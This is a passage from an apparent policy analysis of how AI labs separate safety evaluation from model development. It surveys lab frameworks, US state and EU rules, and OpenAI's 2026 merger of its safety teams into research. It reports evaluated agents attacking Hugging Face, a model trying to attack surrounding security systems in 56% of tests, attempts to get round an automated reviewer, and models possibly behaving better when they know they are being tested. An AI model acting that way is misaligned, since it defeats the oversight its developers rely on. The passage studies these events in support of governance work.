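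Carrigan's conclusion was more modest than the one Salazar drew from Deepwater Horizon. In his 2017 book, Carrigan argued that combining missions is sometimes better than separating them, even though combined regulators perform worse on average. His case is strongest where two jobs depend on each other's information, as offshore leasing and safety did. A lab's evaluators depend on its developers in the same way, so a board should expect separation to have drawbacks even when it is the right choice.

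### Reforms that follow disasters

Warnings came before the reforms in all four cases. Critics attacked the AEC for more than a decade, investigators reported gifts to MMS staff in 2008, the Challenger inquiry described NASA's weak safety system in 1986, and the inspector general criticised the FAA's delegation programme years before the MAX crashes. Despite these warnings, the people in charge mostly kept the existing structure until the political pressure to change it became too great.

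The reformed bodies also still needed people who had learned their trade from the producers. Elizabeth Birnbaum, a former director of MMS, told the commission on the oil spill that no school taught inspectors how drilling rigs worked. She compared inspectors to car mechanics, who have to "spend some time under the hood". Good evaluators of AI models will often have trained models themselves. Putting them in another department doesn't change that, but it can stop them from depending on the developers for promotion.

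These cases do not prove that combining safety with production causes disasters. Carrigan points out that people tend to overestimate how common something is when they can easily remember examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Deepwater Horizon was on television for months, while agencies with mixed duties get no coverage for their uneventful years.

Suppose 100 agencies combine production and safety, another 100 keep them apart, and two agencies in each group have a disaster. Investigators of the combined agencies will notice a conflict of interest and probably recommend a split. Investigators of the separate agencies may find that two organisations failed to share information, and recommend a merger. Someone who collects only cases involving conflicts of interest will have two examples of combined agencies failing and none of separate ones, even though the risk was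 the same. Offshore drilling has had both kinds of reform. Interior merged the work in 1982 because separate agencies had failed, divided it after 2010 because a combined one had failed, and merged it again in 2026 to reduce duplication.

Until April 2010, MMS could have seemed successful. A study it commissioned in the 1990s described a "remarkable decline" in accidents and spills over two decades, and less than three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". If the well had not blown out, few people would now cite MMS as a warning against giving one agency both production and safety duties, even though its structure would have been the same.

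To learn more, researchers would need to compare organisations that separate safety from production with those that combine them, using problems frequent enough to count, such as minor spills, faults that inspectors miss and delays in getting a warning to someone who can act on it. They would also have to include organisations that have never had a disaster. Before reorganising, a lab's board can do a small version of this by asking companies that kept the two jobs together what their safety staff caught and missed.

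## Finding out who evaluates and who decides releases at AI labs today

A reader can judge how separate a lab's safety work is by checking its safety framework and related documents for who tests the model, who recommends what to do about the results, who decides, who can overrule the decision, and who appoints and dismisses each of these people. Labs usually disclose least about appointments and dismissals, although control over them can make safety work less independent than the other answers suggest, as it did at Larkfield, the invented lab, where the president could replace the head of assurance.

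The verbs in these documents matter because a committee that must approve a release can stop it, while one that merely receives briefings may only be able to object. It also matters what happens when people disagree and who can change the rules, but these details are often near the back. The main text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes an expert group whose recommendations the company's leaders "can approve or reject". An appendix adds that the leaders can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

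### OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangements are spread over documents that don't fully match. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026. Between those dates, the company restructured, and two state attorneys general secured powers for a board committee beyond those in the framework.

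OpenAI's own staff, whom the framework calls "our team", do the **testing**. Who belongs to that team is now in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI promises to use outside evaluators if it decides that a model needs deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible".

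The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members. The group approves the threat models, settles doubts about whether the framework covers a particular model, and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can also seek an independent expert's opinion. It can therefore shape the evidence as well as comment on it. OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so there would at least be a record if leaders ignored a warning.

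The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, **decides** on releases and can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. Changes to the framework follow the same process, in which the group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides, so the person the rules are supposed to restrain can also change them.

The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The framework doesn't require the board to agree beforehand.

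The newer documents matter most for finding out who can **overrule** a release decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became an independent board committee in September 2024, with authority to delay a release, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Its other members included Paul Nakasone, who had earlier led both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

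In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) controlled by its original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups, describes these concessions and assesses OpenAI's record on each.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the nonprofit's board. It can require the company to reduce risks, including by halting a release. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

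On paper, this solves part of the problem of a company ignoring harm to outsiders, because the directors are instructed to disregard shareholders' profits. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how it decides what counts as a safety and security issue. For example, a decision to launch before a rival could be a business matter or a safety matter, and the classification determines which rules the directors must follow. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

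There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and had met no resistance. He also said that requests for more information had delayed other models. Testimony about actual delays is better evidence than a policy document, but Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed or for how long.

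The committee is less independent of the company than its legal position suggests. When Not For Private Gain published its report in September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit could therefore dismiss the company's directors only if those directors, as members of the nonprofit's board, voted to dismiss themselves. The nonprofit's leaders had agreed to add, by late October, at least one more director who would serve only on its board.

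Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, may fill that place. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) announces that he is joining the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee, and doesn't mention a seat on the company's board. It also says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A lab already has plenty of people who want to release its models, which is a reason to include someone with his view, though a committee seeking an impartial member might hesitate over how firmly he holds it.

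The committee also depends on the company for information. In 2024 OpenAI said that the company's leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations and that it would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams. Its members work part-time, and the advocates found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. The company must provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, but the agreement governing this is secret.

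Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and looks for faults, and missing public evidence doesn't prove that the committee lacks help. Still, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave Not For Private Gain some support when he testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". An overseer with that view might not ask for its own staff.

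The committee's power to halt a release is little use against a danger that arises during testing, unless someone tells the committee about it. The attack on Hugging Face is a test of how much the committee learns. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents brought down an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed cyber evaluations three days later. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack became known.

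### Anthropic

Anthropic describes most of its arrangements in one document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report on several models, explaining whether their benefits justify their risks.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft a report on them. Other staff look for weaknesses in the report, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with the development or release plans that depend on it. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no separate advisory group to make a formal recommendation.

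Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The post has existed since the policy's first version in 2023, according to GovAI. Under the current version, the officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions, checks major contracts, makes sure that safety work has enough resources, and proposes changes to the policy. The officer also interprets the policy when it is unclear and receives reports of violations.

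That is a lot of power for one person, and it mixes several jobs. An officer who approves a release under a generous reading of the policy may later receive a complaint about that reading. Anthropic has partly dealt with this by letting staff complain, anonymously if they want, to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. A complaint about the officer can go to a board member, and the board receives a summary of complaints every quarter.

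The policy doesn't name the officer or specify who appoints or dismisses one. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. If Kaplan still holds it, one of the two people who approve risk assessments also has a senior role in the research that creates the risks. He will understand the models better than almost any outsider, but he is not independent of capability development as separation requires, and a cautious decision could delay his own research.

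The policy's governance section also gives no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. If both must agree, either can stop a release, but if the chief executive has the final say, the officer is only an adviser. A board could settle this by adding one sentence that specifies which arrangement applies.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the risk report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The Trust is a body of outsiders who hold no shares in Anthropic and whose purpose is to keep the company to its mission. But if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because competitors' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This rule is stricter than OpenAI's for a similar argument. A strict rule is sensible here because executives under commercial pressure will find "others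 are doing it anyway" an attractive excuse.

In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust new powers to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes. The approval power matters because a company could otherwise satisfy a demand for outside review by choosing a friendly reviewer. Reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed and can publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential information.

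The timing makes these reviews less useful for stopping a release. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the executives may have acted on the report. The company hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later. The policy requires an outside review only when the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out information important to judging the risk. In other cases, the Trust has to request a review.

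Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of part of the risk assessment. This may catch mistakes, but it can't replace an outside review, especially because the assessment concerns whether Anthropic's models are trustworthy.

Other people at Anthropic can notice a bad decision even if they can't reverse it. At least 200 employees receive the final report in full. About once a year the company pays an outside firm to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the firm doesn't judge whether the decisions were good. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. OpenAI's leadership approves changes to its own framework.

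The Trust is powerful mainly because it can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, who can replace the chief executive. The trustees choose their own successors, and in July 2026 they added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, according to Anthropic (2026). This makes the Trust more independent than a committee whose members the chief executive appoints. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, according to Anthropic's 2023 description of it.

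### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Outsiders can learn less about the other three labs. Google DeepMind (2025) said it tests for early signs of dangerous abilities, assesses the risks as a whole and explicitly determines whether they are acceptable. In April 2026 it added a new level of capability to track. These details explain the method but don't identify who decides whether a risk is acceptable.

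The February 2025 version of Google's framework was more specific. It assigned approval of the response to a dangerous capability to "appropriate" corporate governance bodies, and named three internal councils as examples. Google DeepMind said that spring that one of them, the AGI Safety Council, was led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist. As at Anthropic, a senior scientist had a central role in the safety process. The word "appropriate" leaves Google free to choose which council reviews a response.

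Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, research and product teams and reviewers from other disciplines assessed the remaining risk. Senior leaders then decided whether to approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The board could in theory overrule them, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him over a release.

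In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI planned to make particular employees, called risk owners, responsible for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Staff would then know whom to approach, but a risk owner could also be a developer, and the framework didn't set up a separate body to recommend or approve releases.

The table lists each lab's arrangements and the date of the source text. "Not specified" means the framework does not settle the matter, though the lab may have an internal rule.

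| Lab and date of text | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who appoints and dismisses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025, with the October 2025 agreements) | Staff, sometimes with outside evaluators | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | Leadership appoints the advisory group; the nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors |
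| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal experts | No separate body; staff and outsiders comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board; it and the Trust must approve reports that lean heavily on competitors' risks | Officer's appointment not specified; the Trust can choose most directors |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025 for decisions) | Staff | Not specified | Internal councils or similar bodies | Not specified | Not specified |
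| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Not specified | Senior leaders | Not specified; the chief executive controls most shareholder votes | Not specified |
| xAI (August 2025) | Staff | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

None of these frameworks protects the chief evaluator from dismissal by the leaders whose models she tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have placed most of their independent oversight in top-level bodies that receive evidence from inside the company. This helps if executives want to ignore a clear warning, but much less if, as at Larkfield, they limit the testing and the warning never becomes clear.

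### Scores from outside raters

Two organisations have tried to score how well the labs manage risk. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated the labs' published practices in July 2025. Its ratings cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that work. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, asked a panel of experts to grade the companies for its AI Safety Index. The index's December 2025 edition covered governance and accountability as one of several subjects.

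| Lab | SaferAI, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| xAI | 18% | D |

SaferAI and the Institute both put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the other labs, and neither thought any lab was doing well. They disagreed about Meta, which SaferAI rated slightly above Google DeepMind and the Institute rated a full grade below it.

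These totals combine structure with many other things, so a board can't use them to judge whether a lab's evaluators are independent. They also depend heavily on what companies publish. A lab with a good internal process will score badly if its framework is vague, and a lab whose managers ignore an excellent framework may score well. The scores predate the Trust's new powers at Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator can use them to decide which lab to question first, but would then need to ask the five questions directly.

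### California and New York

The main duties in California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. Each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains its approach to several matters. The one closest to internal structure is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

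The company must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside assessors. But the law lets the company choose its own practices. A lab could put its head of research in charge of testing and release, describe this accurately in its framework, and comply.

The law has more force once a company has made a commitment, which gives labs a reason to promise less. If a company's framework gives a safety committee a vote on every release, skipping the vote could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million. The company can change the framework, but it must publish a significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

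In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of California's law and the EU's code of practice. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. According to Not For Private Gain, the newer document leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. If so, OpenAI could probably change or bypass the group's role without breaking the part of California's law that requires companies to follow their frameworks.

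California also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel for concerns and pass the reports to its officers and directors at least quarterly. This can get a warning past a manager who wants to suppress it, but the employee gets no say over the release and still needs to know enough about the model to have a concern.

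New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, came closer to specifying who should be in charge. It required a developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". This would not have required separate leadership, because the senior person could have been the head of research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Its duties are due to begin in January 2027. Like California, New York relies mainly on companies publishing a framework and following it.

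### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to things such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act doesn't prescribe how companies structure their teams or reporting lines. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

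Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to define "clear responsibilities" for managing systemic risk at every level. The code divides these into four jobs, which closely resemble the Three Lines Model:

- **Oversight** of the whole process, for example by a committee of the board.
- **Ownership** of the risks, by executives who run the activities that create them. The head of research is one of the code's examples.
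- **Support and monitoring**, which includes carrying out risk assessments, by an executive such as a chief risk officer.
- **Assurance** that the process is adequate, from internal auditors or outside experts, for the board or another independent body.

The code then describes an arrangement that will count as meeting this commitment, in which the executive responsible for support and monitoring "must not also be responsible for" core business that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. A chief science officer could therefore own the risks from his research, but someone else would have to lead the monitoring. If Kaplan is still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the company would need another executive in that role to meet the commitment this way.

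Of the three, this comes closest to demanding separate leadership, but it is not a legal requirement. A company can decline to sign the code and show that it complies with the Act in another way. A company that signs can also propose a different division of responsibilities, but it then loses the benefit of the presumption and has to persuade the regulator that its version works.

The code requires companies to give safety staff more support than the American laws do. Companies that sign must give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must give those who assess it enough independence to reach an unbiased view. Lindqvist at Larkfield could have cited the provision on computing power in her dispute over the cluster, but her president could still have argued that her share was enough. The code also doesn't prevent a chief executive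 from setting the chief risk officer's pay, dismissing that officer or approving a release against the officer's advice.

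## OpenAI's merger of safety and research in 2026

From late 2023, OpenAI gave much of its safety work to separate teams. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under a vice president who also has a senior role in research. This is the best-documented case of a lab moving from separate safety teams towards integration, because reporters obtained an internal memo and OpenAI published several accounts of how it tested its next major model, Astra, in the weeks that followed.

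### The separate teams

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023, and the company gave up looking for a successor. It set up three teams instead, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). It later created two more, and by early 2026 it had closed three of the five.

| Team | Main task | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on aligning AI that surpasses humans | OpenAI closed it in May 2024 |
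| AGI Readiness | Preparing for artificial general intelligence | OpenAI closed it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission | OpenAI closed it in early 2026 and moved its seven staff |
| Preparedness | Assessing models for catastrophic risks | OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree |
| Safety Systems | Making current models safe to deploy | It has answered to the vice president of research and safety since July 2026 |

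These closures didn't all remove a check on development, though critics often list them together. Only Preparedness's main job was to inspect new models. Superalignment did research. OpenAI lost people who thought about its long-term direction when AGI Readiness closed and the team's senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned, as The Obsolete Newsletter's *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* reported. Mission Alignment, whose closure Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed, promoted the company's purpose.

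Superalignment's history is relevant because the team had its own name and mission but didn't control its computing power. OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's compute, but it received 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a *New Yorker* investigation that Tech Brew summarised. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune.

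The Preparedness team was also less separate than it looked. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that several teams already shared its work, while the Safety Advisory Group handled governance. OpenAI had removed Aleksander Madry as head of Preparedness in 2024, and Obsolete reported that a later head had also stepped down. OpenAI then hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team in February 2026. A team that keeps changing leaders probably finds it harder to stand up to a research division, so the merger didn't replace a strong and stable oversight team.

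### The July merger

Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving. Zeff reported in Wired that Heidecke's departure followed a reorganisation intended to integrate the safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. She had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

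Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Heidecke's work had included evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The merger therefore affected evaluators as well as the people who build safeguards. Stan also writes that the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, so the company may have been returning to a familiar arrangement.

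In his memo, Chen explained the change by saying that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

There is a good practical reason to involve safety researchers in planning a model's training. Suppose a safety team first sees a model two weeks before launch and finds that it ignores instructions to stay within a restricted part of a computer system. Fixing that properly might require changing the tasks and rewards used in training, which the developers finished a month ago. The team will probably have to add a monitor and hope it catches the bad behaviour. A safety researcher who had helped plan the training could have asked for different rewards while they were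 still easy to change.

The argument is much stronger for building safeguards than for evaluating danger. Evaluators also benefit from seeing a model early, but the company can give them access to snapshots without having them report to the same boss as the developers. In his statement, Chen treated safety as a single kind of work and didn't explain why the people who judge a model should report to research.

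OpenAI gave a similar explanation of its approach to ethics after Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, left in August. A spokesperson said that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams build it into their models, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Bakalar had herself told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should have just one person as its moral centre. She was surely right that everyone should care, but a company also needs someone who will be blamed for keeping quiet if results are worrying days before a launch.

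### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin's summary of the report, the company had given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before an initial public offering.

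Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, defended the restructuring much as Chen did. He said the company's technical progress called for "more robust" safeguards and that the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that, as the outlet understood it, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. Engadget, which had repeated the original report, apologised for the inaccuracy. Constantin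 noted that the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. O'Brien's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* reported that Scandinaro had moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

Despite the headlines, the two accounts agree that separate leaders handle biological risks and cybersecurity, and that Scandinaro is no longer in charge. They differ on whether the people doing this work still form a team. Both could be accurate if the leaders belong to different groups but also report to Jain.

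Whether someone has the job of combining the findings matters more than the name. Constantin's original article said that no single team now had the whole picture, which could be dangerous. For example, the cybersecurity leader might find that a model falls just short of the highest threshold, while the self-improvement leader finds that the same model can design training that fixes many of its own weaknesses. Neither result would stop a release, but together they suggest that the model could soon become much better at hacking. Jain is in a position to notice this, but she is also responsible for the rest of the company's safety work, and a dedicated head of preparedness would have had more time to look for it.

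### Who is left to object

As head of safety, Jain can object, so critics of the merger go too far when they argue that OpenAI has nobody left whose job is to do so. But Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen, the head of research, as aidatumpoint pointed out in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. If Jain wants more time to test a model and Glaese disagrees, her next appeal within her reporting line is to Chen. She might also get a hearing from the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

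Glaese led alignment and knows the subject well. She may be more willing to delay a model than a safety chief with less influence over research. Like the general who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, she can settle a dispute quickly, but she oversees some of the people who make the models and some who inspect them. If Chen judges her partly on how fast research moves, Glaese has a reason to prefer reassuring test results.

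The critics also point to how many safety leaders left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Heidecke, Bakalar, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. However, the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Sam Altman's deputy left at about the same time, and one person familiar with the changes told Axios that the company was finally clearing out underperforming leaders. OpenAI lost a lot of safety experience just as it reorganised the work, but the departures don't show that it was pushing out people who objected to launches, because it was replacing executives across the company.

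### What happened to the next models

Within a month of the merger, OpenAI slowed down Astra, its next big model. Staff ran the crucial evaluations over a few days, and OpenAI announced restrictions on the work within a day of concluding that the model might have reached the Critical threshold. The slowdown suggests that the merger had not silenced the safety staff, and the timing shows that bad news passed quickly through the new reporting lines.

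The delay was real and expensive. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official confirming that OpenAI had told the administration about it voluntarily. According to Axios, this may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing one of its own models because of its cyber capabilities. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause training, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. It later delayed another release, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

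A clear written rule may deserve more of the credit than the merger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023 and revised in 2025, already required stronger safeguards for a model at this level. Some outside experts also thought OpenAI had acted late. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on 25 July that, in their view, the models that hacked another company that month might already have crossed the threshold for a pause under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level lower.

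In the Hugging Face incident, staff noticed suspicious activity in late June but let the evaluation continue. The incident shows that having a separate head of safety did not guarantee that an early warning would stop an evaluation. It would be unfair to blame the merger, since Chen's memo became public only in July.

OpenAI has since changed what happens after a warning. Its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, software is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This is a sensible use of integration, because researchers can often explain strange behaviour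 fastest and the default is to stop. The published description doesn't cover what happens if the researchers are sure it is a false alarm and the safety staff aren't.

The test results also improved. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same week Wired reported the merger, and acknowledged that the model showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. For Astra, the company built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong. Each model had a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer that had refused to let it take an action.

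These are large improvements, though OpenAI designed the tests, and the model might have behaved better than usual if it recognised them as tests. They are poor evidence for the merger because OpenAI attributed Astra's better behaviour to "several long-running alignment workstreams", some of which must have begun before the July reorganisation of the safety teams.

It is harder to find out whether evaluators have less time than they used to. Chen's memo confirms that OpenAI releases models faster, but each model may not be tested less. If a company halves the time between launches from twelve weeks to six, its evaluators can still spend four weeks on each model by starting on snapshots during training. Complaints about hurried testing also predate the merger. In 2024 an anonymous employee told a newspaper that staff had planned a launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to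 release. To settle the matter, an auditor would need to know how many days evaluators had with a nearly finished version of each model before and after July 2026.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he announced his resignation and wrote that the company's "culture is broken". He thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

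He objected mainly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are getting bigger as the models become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

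Robinson's testimony is valuable because he saw what evaluators found and how the company described it to the public. It is less useful as evidence about the merger, because he worked under the new arrangement for about three months and was criticising a way of releasing models that OpenAI had followed for years. If he is right that the problem is cultural, moving evaluators to another department would not be enough, because they would still work in a company that expects to fix problems after launch. But if developers no longer controlled evaluators' promotions, that might, over time, change what evaluators are willing to report.

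OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn for what it called a "breach of trust". The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Earlier reports had described the dispute as being over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. OpenAI defended its decision, but the researchers said it would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

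An outsider can't judge who was right without seeing what the researchers did with the information. A lab must be able to dismiss someone in any department who leaks secrets. But colleagues who don't know the facts may draw their own conclusions, and they will find it easier to believe the company if someone independent of the research leadership has reviewed the case.

### Too many changes at once

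OpenAI reorganised its safety work while preparing for a share listing that could value it at about $1 trillion. Its annual revenue was running at about $40 billion in August, behind an estimated $47 billion at Anthropic, according to Calcalist. The listing and the revenue gap would give any management a reason to launch quickly, even with a completely separate safety division. If OpenAI's testing proves to have worsened after July, possible causes would include the merger, the listing, competition with Anthropic and the faster release schedule that Chen gave as a reason for the merger.

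The evidence in OpenAI's favour has the same weakness. The company slowed Astra just after a widely reported attack by its own agents, when regulators, reporters and future investors were all watching. Astra's hacking ability was also unusually easy to demonstrate, because experts could watch it break into a hardened browser. Almost any safety structure might have produced a delay in those conditions.

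An ordinary launch would reveal more about the merger, especially if the test results were ambiguous, a competitor was about to release something similar and no recent scandal had made executives cautious. If Jain asked for another three weeks in that situation, Glaese would have to choose between her safety and research responsibilities, and the public would probably never hear about it.

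## Choosing how far to separate evaluation from development

OpenAI's merger moved its evaluators closer to the developers, but a lab could also separate them much further. It could put evaluators in the development team, in a separate team under the same executive, under a safety head who reports to the chief executive, or under the board. It could also invite outside evaluators to work inside the lab, or leave the judgement to an external body. Greater separation makes it harder for developers to influence what evaluators report, but it usually also makes it harder for evaluators to find problems. Most labs will therefore need more than one of these arrangements.

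### Evaluators who answer to management

An evaluator inside the development team sees a model from the start of training and can ask the developers why it behaves oddly. When she finds a problem, they can still change the training. But her boss wants to launch the model and controls her pay and her next job. She probably won't falsify a result. She is more likely to choose tests that are easy to run, stop testing once the model passes, and describe a borderline score as reassuring. This arrangement helps catch problems early, provided someone else repeats the important tests before release.

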